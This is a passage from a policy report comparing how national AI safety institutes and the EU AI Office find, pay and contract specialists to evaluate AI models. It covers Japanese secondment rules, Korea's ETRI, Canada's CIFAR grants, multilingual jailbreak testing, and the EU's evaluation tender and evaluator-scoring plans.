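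AISI Japan addresses part of this risk. Secondees must keep confidential information to themselves, and their companies cannot bid for contracts on projects in which the secondee is directly involved, but can bid for all other contracts. For example, a security company that lends an engineer to the security team may still bid to supply the technical team with a new set of test data. The engineer works in the same small office and could hear what the technical team wants before other bidders do. The engineer could then pass this on during the monthly day back at the company, and it would be hard to distinguish a confidential detail from general knowledge about the institute's plans.

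A wider ban would protect the institute better but would make companies less willing to lend staff. The institute has about 30 staff and ¥8.8 billion to spend, so it needs the same Japanese technology companies both to lend it staff and to work as contractors. It could reduce the conflict of interest by using company secondees for jobs such as building software, and giving its own employees or university researchers the final say on test criteria and contracts.

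Officials on loan from ministries are less of a problem, because the institute works for the government anyway. But they too may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the ministry they will return to, such as one about an AI system it has promoted.

National laboratories offer another source of specialists, with fewer commercial interests. The Cabinet Office noted that Japan's laboratories have knowledge of AI safety, but that the institute merely uses their results and has not become their coordinator. In March 2026 officials consulted four of the laboratories about the institute's future. Comments from these and other government consultations included a request to strengthen the institute while preserving the variety of the laboratories' own research. Researchers who hold concurrent posts can stay in their field, and the Cabinet Office wants working for the institute to help their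 careers. But they divide their time, and a laboratory has little reason to give up its best people for a project that appears under the institute's name.

### Korea: a unit of a large laboratory

Korea's AI Safety Institute is a unit of ETRI, which lists it beside its laboratories for AI computing and telecommunications and its regional research divisions. The institute's *AISI Career* requires applicants to use ETRI's recruitment website, so ETRI's personnel rules affect whom the institute can hire and on what terms.

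ETRI is far larger than IPA's AI safety secretariat. At the end of 2023 it had about 2,700 employees and an annual research budget of $560 million, according to MWC Barcelona's trade fair profile, *Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute*. It can in principle move some of its 1,900 researchers to the safety institute and take them back when a project ends. This would give evaluators longer careers than one- or two-year loans do, and the institute would keep more of their knowledge.

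ETRI's recruitment notice *2022년 2차 정규직 및 실무직 공개채용* (2022) predates Korea's AI safety institute but shows how ETRI normally hires. ETRI offered up to 37 jobs in 35 fields, mostly permanent research posts. It reserved up to four for people doing research in place of military service, and up to three for people who intended to found a company. The largest category had 23 posts in 22 fields.

Such a round suits a laboratory that replaces a few people in many fields every year, but it is spread too thinly to build a team of evaluators from scratch. The entire 2022 round would have been just large enough to staff one institute the size of Japan's. A new unit therefore needs transfers from other laboratories or its own recruitment round, and its managers have to persuade ETRI to put AI safety before other research.

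In 2022 ETRI required applicants to meet the conditions for appointment in the law on state public officials and in its own personnel rules. ETRI and the legislature set these conditions for a much wider group of employees, and the institute is bound by them. They are not a citizenship rule like the one in the AI Office's notices, but a foreign evaluator who wanted to work at the institute would have to satisfy ETRI, regardless of the institute director's preference.

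In June 2024, before the institute opened, ETRI's president, Bang Seung-chan, said he wanted to recruit a leading scholar as its director. He hinted that Ha Jung-woo, then head of the AI innovation centre at Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver, was a possibility, according to Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute*. The newspaper linked this ambition to looser government rules for public research institutes, which it said made it easier for them to attract talent.

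Kim Myung-joo became the first director instead. Bang's remark shows that ETRI was looking for people at companies whose products the institute might test, and that officials thought the old rules would have made this harder. But the remark was only a hint and does not show that ETRI offered Ha the job, so the episode can't be counted as a failed recruitment like the Italian one.

When the institute opened in November 2024, Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that the institute was short of staff, and that some observers thought its position inside ETRI had left it with too few people to strengthen international cooperation. These observers were judging a body that had only just started work, and their concern was diplomacy more than testing, so the report is not evidence that Korean evaluators were refusing to join.

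On the same day, Korea launched a consortium of 24 companies and other institutions, with the institute at its centre. Kim said each company and university had presented what it could contribute. The arrangement resembles Japan's working groups. Japan's Cabinet Office groups Korea with Singapore and Canada as countries that rely on open-source tools and their research communities, in contrast to Britain and the United States, where the government has built its own capacity to evaluate models.

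A consortium can give a small institute test data, computing equipment and advice that it could not buy, but the consortium's members also have an interest in tests that their products pass. Kim told reporters that the institute was not a regulator and that the members would share solutions so that safety rules would not hold companies back. This approach makes it easier for companies to cooperate, but evaluators who depend on them for data and expertise need enough experience to recognise when a test is too easy.

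## Canada, France, Singapore and India: institutes that work through universities and research networks

Korea's institute relies on a consortium for data and advice, but its own staff work for ETRI. Canada relied more on outsiders when it launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, setting up an office inside a government department and paying academics and a federal research organisation to do most of the research. Singapore put its institute's technical work in a university centre, France's institute coordinates four existing public bodies, and India's institute runs projects with universities and other partners.

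### How Canada divides the work and the money

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department that hosts the institute, has a dedicated office that leads policy coordination and international work, according to the department's *Question Period Note* (2025). The note is a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute supports research through two organisations. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, awards grants to academics who propose their own projects. The National Research Council (NRC), the government's research organisation, runs projects that the government chooses (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The institute had started 13 of these government projects by late 2025, on subjects such as deepfake detection, autonomous AI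 agents and tests for AI models.

According to *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), the government gave the institute C$50 million over five years, of which C$27 million went to CIFAR. That left C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for the office, the NRC's projects and everything else.

The department gave no headcount in its briefing, but these sums limit how many people the institute can employ. If one employee costs C$200,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, C$4.6 million would pay for 23 people. The real number is probably much lower, because the NRC's projects and their computing are paid for from the same money, unless the department pays some of the staff from its general budget. Even 23 people would be fewer than the AI Office has in its AI Safety unit alone, and some of the 23 would be policy officers.

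In June 2026 the government promised the institute another C$50 million in its national AI strategy, according to BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. If this too covers five years, the institute will have about C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap. The government wants to expand its ability "to conduct transparent evaluations of AI models" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

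In December the minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, added C$2 million for cybersecurity research, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). He did so days after an apparent attack on a government export-control system that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, presumably because the government wanted to be seen to respond. At the rate above, C$2 million would pay ten people for one year, but because the money is for research, most of it may go to outside teams.

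### How a grant reaches a researcher

The department pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement, a contract that sets the purpose of the money but leaves CIFAR to run the programme. A council led by two co-directors advises CIFAR, and its members are research experts and representatives of CIFAR and the NRC. According to CIFAR, the council meets monthly by Zoom and its members receive a small annual honorarium. In late 2024, anyone active in Canadian AI with expertise in safety could apply for a seat by sending a CV and a statement of up to 250 words.

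Canada gets advice from senior researchers at almost no cost. But they have full-time jobs elsewhere and meet 12 times a year, so it is easier for them to choose good projects than to respond when a company releases a dangerous model.

CIFAR's first ten awards, called Catalyst Grants, were for C$100,000 each, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, leads a project on the hidden reasons behind the decisions of large language models. Other projects aim to stop models from memorising private information and to build a tool that detects foreign interference. CIFAR also funds two Solution Networks, which are larger, longer-term teams. One studies AI-generated material in court cases, and the other tries to make models fairer to speakers of minority dialects.

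CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Catalyst Grants made up C$1 million of this, so the two networks probably received most of the rest. Spread evenly over five years, CIFAR's C$27 million would be C$5.4 million a year, more than twice what it awarded in 2025.

Canada also joined the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Four Canadian teams will each receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). If all four received the maximum and had no other funding, Canada's C$1 million would last about 18 months.

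| Programme | Projects | Money | Time to first awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst Grants | 10 | C$100,000 each | About 7 months after the institute's launch |
| Solution Networks | 2 | Up to C$1.4 million in total, by subtraction | About 12 months after the launch |
| Alignment Project | 4 | Up to C$165,000 a year each | About 7 months after Canada's agreement with Britain |

A grant of C$100,000 would pay a postdoctoral researcher C$70,000 a year for about 17 months, leaving nothing for computing. That is enough to try out an idea, such as a new way of checking whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. An evaluator could later use the method, but the researcher has no duty to test a particular company's model or to answer questions from the minister.

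One advantage of grants over jobs is that CIFAR can support both Canadian and international experts. The researchers remain employees of their universities, so the government's hiring rules do not apply to them. CIFAR is also using part of its C$27 million to help the national AI institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal hire staff scientists for safety work, according to Hemmadi. Those scientists are closer to permanent evaluators, although they do not work for the government either.

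### Canada starts hiring evaluators

By May 2026, eighteen months after the institute's launch, National Research Council Canada (NRC) was looking for someone to set up a laboratory to evaluate the safety of advanced AI systems, with money from the institute. The job notice, *AI Safety Lab Lead (RCO)*, describes the laboratory as "a new capability".

National Research Council Canada sets pay ranges by occupational group and level. It offered the laboratory's leader, whose job is coded RCO-04, C$119,688 to C$168,192 a year. That is about €75,000 to €105,000 at C$1.60 to the euro, compared with about €60,000 in basic pay for a grade-14 contract agent at the AI Office. The gap is narrower after tax because Canadian employees pay ordinary income tax, and leading a laboratory is a more senior job than being a technology specialist.

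The width of the salary range may be more useful to the NRC than its starting point. The top is 41% above the bottom, so if managers can start experienced recruits near the top, they can reward experience within a single level. The AI Office's managers, by contrast, must start contract agents at the first step of their grade.

The NRC competes for specialists with other parts of the Canadian government. The Communications Security Establishment, the country's signals-intelligence agency, advertised for a machine-learning researcher in early 2026 at C$120,955 to C$178,023 (*Strategic Machine Learning Researcher*). The top of that range is only 6% higher than the NRC's, which suggests that the NRC's pay is normal for the Canadian government and includes no premium for AI safety.

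The NRC has also advertised for an evaluation specialist at level CS-2, in the computer systems group. According to National Research Council Canada's *AI Evaluation Specialist (CS-2)*, the specialist sets up and monitors large tests of several models and agents, maintains the testing protocols, adapts benchmarks and helps to analyse the results. Applicants need a university degree in computer science, computer engineering or a related field. This work resembles that of the engineers in the hacking test described at the start, and few research grants would pay anyone to do it every day.

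The citizenship and security rules for these jobs are less clear. In 2026, the department that hosts the institute offered a student policy job that required Canadian citizenship, English, and a security clearance at Reliability or Secret level (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026). Reliability is the basic check on federal employees, and Secret allows access to classified information. If evaluators also had to be citizens, the government could not hire the many foreign researchers at Canadian universities, although CIFAR could still fund them. But a student job in policy is weak evidence about the rules for an engineer at the NRC, which hires separately.

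Job notices show that the Canadian government created posts for evaluators, and that it did so late, but they don't show that it has had trouble hiring. An unsuccessful search, candidates who refused, or a decision to fund research first could each explain the timing. The last fits best with how the government divided the original C$50 million.

### The request to examine OpenAI

A mass shooting soon led the government to ask the institute for a quick answer. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 because of worrying interactions but had not told the police. She had then opened a second account.

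After meeting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early March, Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and give his office technical advice, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026). On 10 April he announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was working on a report, according to CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

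Less than three weeks later, on 30 April, he gave reporters a different account. He said the institute was still settling "the parameters of exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI" and that the talks covered sensitive information about algorithms (Canadian Press report in Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). This account deserves more weight because it is more detailed and less flattering to the government. It means that eight weeks after the minister's request, the institute had not agreed on what it would see. The report he promised does not appear to have been published.

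The delay, like the Commission's wait for access to Mythos, is poor evidence of a staff shortage, although more experienced staff might have shortened the talks. The AI Office can fine a company that refuses, but Solomon could only warn OpenAI that all options were on the table.

The request was also a poor fit for the research programme. Solomon said that OpenAI's software had flagged the shooter and that human assessors had decided not to go to the police. To judge that decision, the institute would have to study the company's threshold for calling the police and how its staff had applied it in other cases, which would probably mean reading private conversations. This work requires people who know content moderation and privacy law as well as AI models. CIFAR could not have recruited them through a research competition in time, because its first awards took seven months and the minister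 wanted advice at once.

### Singapore and a test in ten languages

Singapore divides responsibility for its AI safety institute between a government agency and a university. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is in charge of the institute overall, sets basic policy and deals with other governments, according to Singapore AISI. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University leads the technical work with IMDA. IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund the centre, according to IMDA's *Redefining AI safety* (2026).

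The Digital Trust Centre has had a S$50 million grant since October 2022, two years before Singapore launched its safety institute. Singapore could therefore add the institute to an existing research centre. But the grant covers all the centre's work on trust technologies, including AI safety, so it can't be compared directly with Canada's C$50 million.

Singapore co-leads the testing work of the international network of institutes. The members wanted to know whether language models' safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore brought together language and technical experts from across the network, who tested ten languages and five categories: violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore's minister then announced a joint report with Japan, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces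 three new AI governance initiatives*.

Ten languages and five categories make 50 combinations, and for each one somebody has to check that the translated question is still a request for something harmful and whether the model's answer helps with it. No institute of 20 or 30 people could employ specialists in Farsi, Kiswahili, Korean and seven other languages, but the network needed only a few people in each country for a short time. Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. France probably supplied French, since the Canadian government did not list it among its contributions.

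Telugu is spoken mainly in southern India, so the Indian government could have found far more native speakers than Canada could. But India was not among the ten network members listed in the Canadian government's 2025 briefing. India's institute was therefore outside the group that lends evaluators, which makes it a poor example of borrowing them from abroad. Its capacity depends mostly on the skills of its partners' staff and the length of each project.

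Joint testing works well when members can divide a task by language and the models are already public. It would work less well for a hacking test on an unreleased model, because each additional team makes a leak more likely.

Singapore is turning to companies to test everyday AI products. It plans to certify private AI testing firms, and its testing programme has covered 30 applications from 14 sectors since February 2025, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*. This allows more testing without many more public employees, though the government needs some specialists to judge which firms are competent. An application such as a bank's customer-service assistant is easier to test than the general-purpose model behind it, so testing 30 applications does not show that the same firms could measure the risk of a cyberattack.

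### France: four bodies that already employ specialists

France inaugurated its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. It brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer-science institute Inria, the government's digital expertise service PEReN, and LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing. Employees of these four bodies do the institute's work.

LNE (2025) says it has specialised in measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations in language processing, image processing and robotics. That is about 100 a year, and more experience than an institute founded in 2024 could have. Its staff know how to design a fair test, repeat it and report the uncertainty. But many of the evaluations must predate chatbots, and measuring how often a program misreads an image is different from finding out whether a model can attack a network.

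France can draw on ANSSI, whose experts defend government systems, to test a hacking model. The test could combine ANSSI's knowledge of attacks, LNE's measurement methods and Inria's research on models, without anyone changing employer. Getting these experts' time is difficult because each body has its own managers and obligations. For example, an ANSSI engineer will probably put responding to an attack on a hospital ahead of testing a model.

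France's 2026 budget adds 18 full-time posts to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, the prime minister's service that includes ANSSI, and cuts 25 posts elsewhere in the same budget programme, according to the French Senate. Some of the new staff may help with AI evaluation, but the secretariat has many other security tasks, so they can't be counted as INESIA staff.

### Access, secrets and speed

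In all four countries, access to unreleased models depends on the companies. When Canada launched its institute, the government had not decided whether to ask for models before release. Hemmadi reported that the British institute had struggled to get access even after eight large developers agreed to let it test their models. Canada has since signed a memorandum of understanding on research and testing with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. According to TechNode Global, Singapore's IMDA and safety institute are working with Microsoft on a framework for governments' access to the most advanced models, including a joint white paper. Because they are still exploring the framework, Singapore appears to have no settled right to such access.

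Melika Carroll, Cohere's head of global government affairs, proposed in 2024 that governments recognise one another's assessments. She argued that testing takes start-ups time and money, and that they would take part more readily if it covered what customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias. Recognition would help small institutes most. Canada's, for example, could rely on a British test instead of repeating it, but would then miss any mistake in that test. Carroll's list suits a company that sells to businesses, and an institute that followed it would have little reason to test whether models can help people make weapons.

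Secrecy can be harder to manage in university research. A company that lends an unreleased model wants to know exactly who can use it, and universities have students, visitors and shared computers. Academics also need to publish, but an evaluator's most important result may be a way round a safeguard, which nobody should publish. A university can set up a closed team, but it then gives up much of the openness that attracts researchers. Canada's planned laboratory at the NRC would give the country a place for confidential work inside government, and France already has one in ANSSI.

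Universities are also slow to change direction. An academic project chosen because of a new model might begin seven months later, when the developer has probably replaced that model. The delay matters little for research on general methods, which should apply to the next model too. France can in principle act fastest, because its specialists are already employed and need only a decision from their managers.

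### When the money runs out

The Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, which is separate from the safety institute, pays universities to recruit and keep leading AI researchers. In July 2025, CIFAR and the three national AI institutes warned the government that they would have no money to recruit more researchers after March 2026, according to Castanet's *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers*. They wrote that chairs had already left for Elon Musk's xAI, ETH Zurich and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They added that uncertainty about 2026 was already affecting decisions, because academics look for jobs nine to 12 months ahead.

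The four organisations were asking for C$186 million over ten years, so they had a reason to stress the danger. They did not say how many researchers had left. The number of chairs rose from 126 at the time of the letter to 143 in May 2026. That month CIFAR awarded the last C$24 million of the programme's C$162.2 million to 42 professors, according to The Logic (2026). In June the government promised about 70 more chairs. So the gap did not cause a general exodus, although the total doesn't show whether those who left were the most sought-after.

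Safety projects are more exposed to losing staff than the chairs are. The 42 professors who hold chairs received an average of about C$570,000, nearly six times a Catalyst Grant. They also usually have a university post, which the postdoctoral researchers who write the test software often lack. When a C$100,000 project ends, its findings may be published, but the person who knows why the software fails on certain models may have left for a company. At the NRC, maintaining the benchmarks and protocols is part of the evaluation specialist's job, so a successor would at least inherit them in working order.

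## Contractors, expert panels and outside evaluators at the AI Office

Like Canada, the AI Office pays outsiders for part of its technical work. Contractors design tests for it, the 60 members of the Scientific Panel advise it, and other EU bodies provide expertise. AI companies also use independent evaluators, and in 2026 the Office began to work out who is qualified to be one.

### The technical-assistance tender

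In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts to help the Office monitor compliance with the AI Act, especially by assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models. Bidders had until 25 August. The Digital Europe Programme, which supports digital technology in the EU, funds the contracts, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. The Office could therefore buy evaluation work without waiting for the posts that depend on the 2027 budget.

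The Commission split the work into six lots, and organisations could bid for any of them separately. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for public contracts, lists the lots' values in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025). They add up to €9.08 million, the total also given in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), on the Romanian tender website licitatia.ro, puts the estimate at €9.33 million. The Commission may have revised the sum, but the difference is less than 3%.

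| Lot | Value | Contractors that have become public |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI as a subcontractor |
| Sociotechnical risks, such as bias | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
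| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | – |

According to the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the first five lots involve similar tasks. Contractors hold workshops with the Office and produce a risk model, with scenarios and thresholds, that describes how an AI model could cause harm. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a criminal group with little skill using a model to break into a hospital's network. The threshold might be the share of practice networks a model has to break into before the Office treats the risk as serious.

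The contractors then write new tests, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and draw up a standard procedure and reporting template. They also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards. When the Office asks, they carry out more complex evaluations, such as red-teaming and uplift studies. An uplift study measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

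Only the Commission will have the new tests, so companies cannot train their models to pass them. But this secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the Commission got good value for its money.

The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing agents on many kinds of task. Together these form a larger version of the harness in the hacking example at the start of the report, and the Office's own engineers would otherwise have to build and maintain them.

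### Who won the contracts

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for three years, according to its *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risks. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for evaluation engineering.

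SecureBio plans to adapt tests it already has, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and to write new ones for biological threats that existing tests miss (SecureBio 2026). It will also compare models' results with those of human experts. The AI Safety unit would have had difficulty doing this itself because, according to Commissioner Virkkunen, its technical staff come mainly from cybersecurity. The contract with SecureBio gave the Commission both a working biology test and the people who understand it.

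Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, leads the work on sociotechnical risks. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began with a meeting in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the Office prepare the code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The technology consultancy Capgemini leads a group with the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, the French measurement laboratory, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The article does not name the lot, but the tasks it describes match those of the cyber offence lot. The contractors build tools and carry out assessments on request. ITPro suggests that the work could lead to mandatory technical audits before companies release their most capable models,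 but that goes well beyond the contract, and the AI Act does not require companies to get the Office's approval before a release.

Capgemini's cyber contract became public in November 2026, nine months after FAR.AI announced its own. Capgemini may have started work earlier. If it did not, the Office had no contractor for its most expensive lot when Mythos set off the debate about models that can hack, or when the Office sent its first safety questions in August.

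SamuelK had complained that tenders for AI work usually go to standard consultancies that know the paperwork but lack AI expertise. His company sells help with bids, so he had a commercial interest in making this claim. The results only partly support him. Consultancies lead two of the three groups whose leaders are public, but both have technical partners, and non-profits lead the third. He also advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, which helps explain why small specialist groups bid together.

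The contractors have announced their plans but no completed work. This is weak evidence of slow progress, because three of the announcements came at the start of the work and the tests are meant to stay private. The Commission could publish how many tests it has received and how many models it has tried them on without revealing what the tests contain.

### What €9 million buys in specialists

If all six contracts last three years, as the two with known lengths do, the tender is worth €3.03 million a year. That would pay for about 15 full-time specialists if each costs a contractor €200,000 a year, including salary, social insurance, management, computing and travel.

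The number of specialists the tender pays for depends mostly on the cost per person. It pays for 20 at €150,000 and ten at €300,000, which an experienced security researcher could easily cost. Using the higher estimate of €9.33 million changes the number by less than one.

By headcount, the tender would add substantially to the Office's capacity. Fifteen specialists would equal about 40% of the 36 people The Next Web counted in the AI Safety unit, and up to about 70% of the unit's technical staff, which numbers at least 21.

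However, it looks much smaller when divided among the lots. The €1.8 million for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks pays for three people a year, and six organisations share the work, so each can contribute half a person's time on average. The sociotechnical lot pays for two people a year across at least seven organisations, which spend part of that time coordinating with one another.

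If an uplift study on biological weapons had 100 participants and each cost €1,000 to recruit and pay, the participants alone would take €100,000, a sixth of that lot's annual budget. The Office can therefore order such a study only occasionally, not for every new model.

Hiring staff directly would be cheaper per person. If a grade 14 contract agent costs €120,000 a year, twice the basic pay, €3.03 million would pay for 25 agents instead of 15 contractors. But the Commission pays for staff and contractors from different parts of the EU budget, so the Office cannot simply replace contractors with staff. Contracting firms can also pay market salaries, unlike the Commission.

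A body with its own evaluators may still buy evaluations. The British government already had a large evaluation team when DSIT, the department that runs the UK AI Security Institute, considered an agreement to buy evaluations of advanced models, research, software and studies with human participants. The notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, was only an early approach to suppliers and gave an indicative value of £19.5 million over three years. At €1.15 to the pound, that is about €7.5 million a year, two and a half times the Commission's tender.

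### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the panel's members for two years, according to The Brussels Times. They advise the Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI models, systemic risks, evaluation methods, and the supervision of products sold in several member states. They also advise on which models belong in the systemic-risk class.

Two of the members, Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko, are researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen in Germany. The institute (2026) lists eight areas of expertise among the members, including capability evaluation, cyber offence, the security of AI companies and the measurement of computing power. If the Commission had spread the 60 members evenly, each area would have seven or eight people. That would be enough to find a reviewer for a test plan, but not to staff several evaluations at once.

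Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can start an investigation by sending the Office a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel must give its reasons and describe the facts. If a panel member showed that a simple change to a prompt gets a model to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, the alert could reach the Office within days, but staff would still have to reproduce the result, question the company and decide what to do. Frequent alerts therefore add to the Office's workload.

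Christoph explains that the Office can also appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. This could bring in, for the length of the evaluation, someone whose salary the Commission could not match.

How much the panel helps the Office depends on how much time its members have. The announcements don't include a number of days or a fee. If each member worked five days a year for the Office, the panel would contribute 300 days, equivalent to one and a half full-time specialists working 200 days a year. At 20 days each, it would contribute the equivalent of six full-time specialists.

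Most panel members presumably have full-time jobs, so the length of each task matters as much as the total time. A professor can review a test plan in two days, but a three-month evaluation requires leave from the university and may involve company secrets that the professor cannot publish. The university would have little reason to agree unless the fee covered the cost of replacing the professor. Unless the Commission offers such terms, the panel is better suited to checking evaluations than to running them.

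The Commission set up an Advisory Forum alongside the panel. Its members come from universities, civil society and companies, and they advise on technical standards and problems in applying the Act. The forum does not supply the Office with evaluators.

### Help from other EU bodies

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, runs the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which studies the algorithms of large online platforms. According to the Commission, the centre has representatives on the AI Board.

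JRC researchers are Commission employees, so the Office can work with them without a tender and share confidential documents more easily than with a contractor. But the Commission has to recruit them under the same law as the Office's staff, and pay at the JRC's largest site, in Ispra, Italy, is 13% lower than in Brussels. The Commission does not say how many JRC researchers work on general-purpose AI, so their contribution is hard to compare with that of the contractors' 15 specialists.

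ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Office's parent department. Anthropic also offered ENISA access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández. The offer does not mean ENISA has tested the model, but it is notable because ENISA cannot fine Anthropic. A company may be more willing to share a dangerous model with security specialists than with a future enforcer. The Office would then depend on what ENISA was free to pass on.

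As an EU agency, ENISA can also eventually offer its contract agents permanent contracts, which the AI Office cannot. But according to the European Commission's *AI and Cyber Action plan factsheet* (2026), the Commission expects ENISA to issue guidance and warnings about attacks that use AI, and to work with member states and industry on fixing software vulnerabilities. In a serious wave of attacks, the people best able to test a hacking model would be busy helping to defend networks.

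In the same plan, the Commission promised a call "to establish an EU evaluation capacity for AI models", as a way to develop expertise in Europe. Such calls normally invite outside organisations to apply for money, so the new evaluators may work at universities, laboratories or companies rather than at the Office.

The EU's research programme is a slower source of tests. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants for EU digital research money, lists a 2025 call for new ways to assess the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI models. The Commission wanted the results to help the Office with its evaluations and companies with their own. Those aims can conflict. Published methods help companies find weaknesses before a release, but the Office also needs tests that companies have not seen, so it is paying for private ones under the tender.

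### Scoring the evaluators that companies hire

The code of practice specifies when companies that provide the most capable models should involve outside evaluators. The Office has to redo more of the evaluation work if companies can choose friendly or inexperienced evaluators.

The Office therefore wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. On 15 July 2026 it presented a proposal at an online workshop, according to the European Commission. From the organisations that answered a public call, the Office had selected 20 for their record in evaluating general-purpose models and the quality of their work on AI governance. Experts from 19 of them took part. Participants asked the Office to clarify parts of the scoring system and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its replies in October and said its views might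 change as the field develops.

Suppose one organisation has tested leading models for five years but earns 80% of its income from a single AI company, while another takes no money from AI companies but has never tested an unreleased model. Both might pass if the Office adds their scores for qualifications and independence, but fail if it sets a minimum for each. A strict standard makes results more credible but reduces the number of evaluators, since AI companies are often the only place to gain experience with unreleased models.

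If 20 organisations qualified, the hypothetical workload of 120 evaluations a year used earlier would require each to carry out an average of six a year in addition to its other work. Many of them specialise in one kind of risk, so some would have far more work than others. Twenty is only the number the Office chose for a workshop, and the real pool could be larger or smaller.

A scoring system also creates work for the Office. Someone has to read evaluators' past reports, check where their money comes from and respond when an organisation disputes its score. A lawyer or an accountant can examine the finances, but judging the quality of an evaluation requires people who have carried out evaluations.

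### Evaluators inside the companies

At the end of November 2026 the Office asked for proposals on embedded evaluations, which it planned to discuss at an online workshop in January 2027. In these evaluations, independent evaluators work with a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, with access similar to an employee's, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

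Such evaluators could find things that a short test of a finished model would miss. They could read the logs of a model that the company uses only internally, see incident records, or hear in advance about a new training method. In the hacking example, they could watch the engineers decide how many attempts to allow the model and ask why they chose that number.

The Office asked who should be allowed to do outside evaluations, and whether a regulator such as itself should grade the evaluators. It asked how evaluators could prove their experience when their best work may be covered by confidentiality agreements. It also asked what access they need, how long they should stay, and how to settle disputes if an evaluation has to expand after it has begun. Finally, it asked about evaluators' right to publish findings, the grounds on which a company could delay or redact a report, and whether readers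 should be told if a redaction affects the conclusions.

Evaluators have a harder time staying independent when they spend months with the people they assess, because they may come to like them or hope for a job at the company. The Office raised the possibility of two common safeguards, rotating individual evaluators and requiring a waiting period between jobs. Both increase the number of evaluators needed. If two people worked at each of ten companies and moved on after a year, rotation would require 20 new evaluators every year, more than half the size of the AI Safety unit. A waiting period would also stop some evaluators from working for the industry, which may make the job less attractive.

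The Office could in principle send its own staff, since it can request the same levels of access that a company's employees have. But this would take up much of its unit, and many of the leading companies are in California. Using outside evaluators would avoid this, though the Office would still need people who can read their reports and notice what is missing.

### The case for buying expertise, and its limits

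The strongest reason to use contractors is to reach people the Office cannot easily employ. The citizenship rule applies to Commission staff but not to everyone who works on a Commission contract. When a reader asked whether organisations outside the EU could bid, SamuelK replied that it seemed so but depended on the country, and that subcontractors did not have to meet the same access rules. He relied partly on a ChatGPT summary of the tender, so his answer is weak evidence of the exact rules. The outcome of the tender is better evidence, since American organisations lead and share the first lot and Oxford academics work on the fifth. The Commission would probably have needed an exception to employ some of these people itself.

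Contractors save time mainly because their teams and tests already exist. A biologist who joined the Office would need months to write what SecureBio could adapt from its existing work. Contractors do not necessarily start sooner than recruits. Technopolis began work in January 2026, about six months after the tender's Romanian listing of 10 July 2025, which is not clearly faster than the Office's own recruitment in 2024. The cyber contract took longer than either if it began only when it became public.

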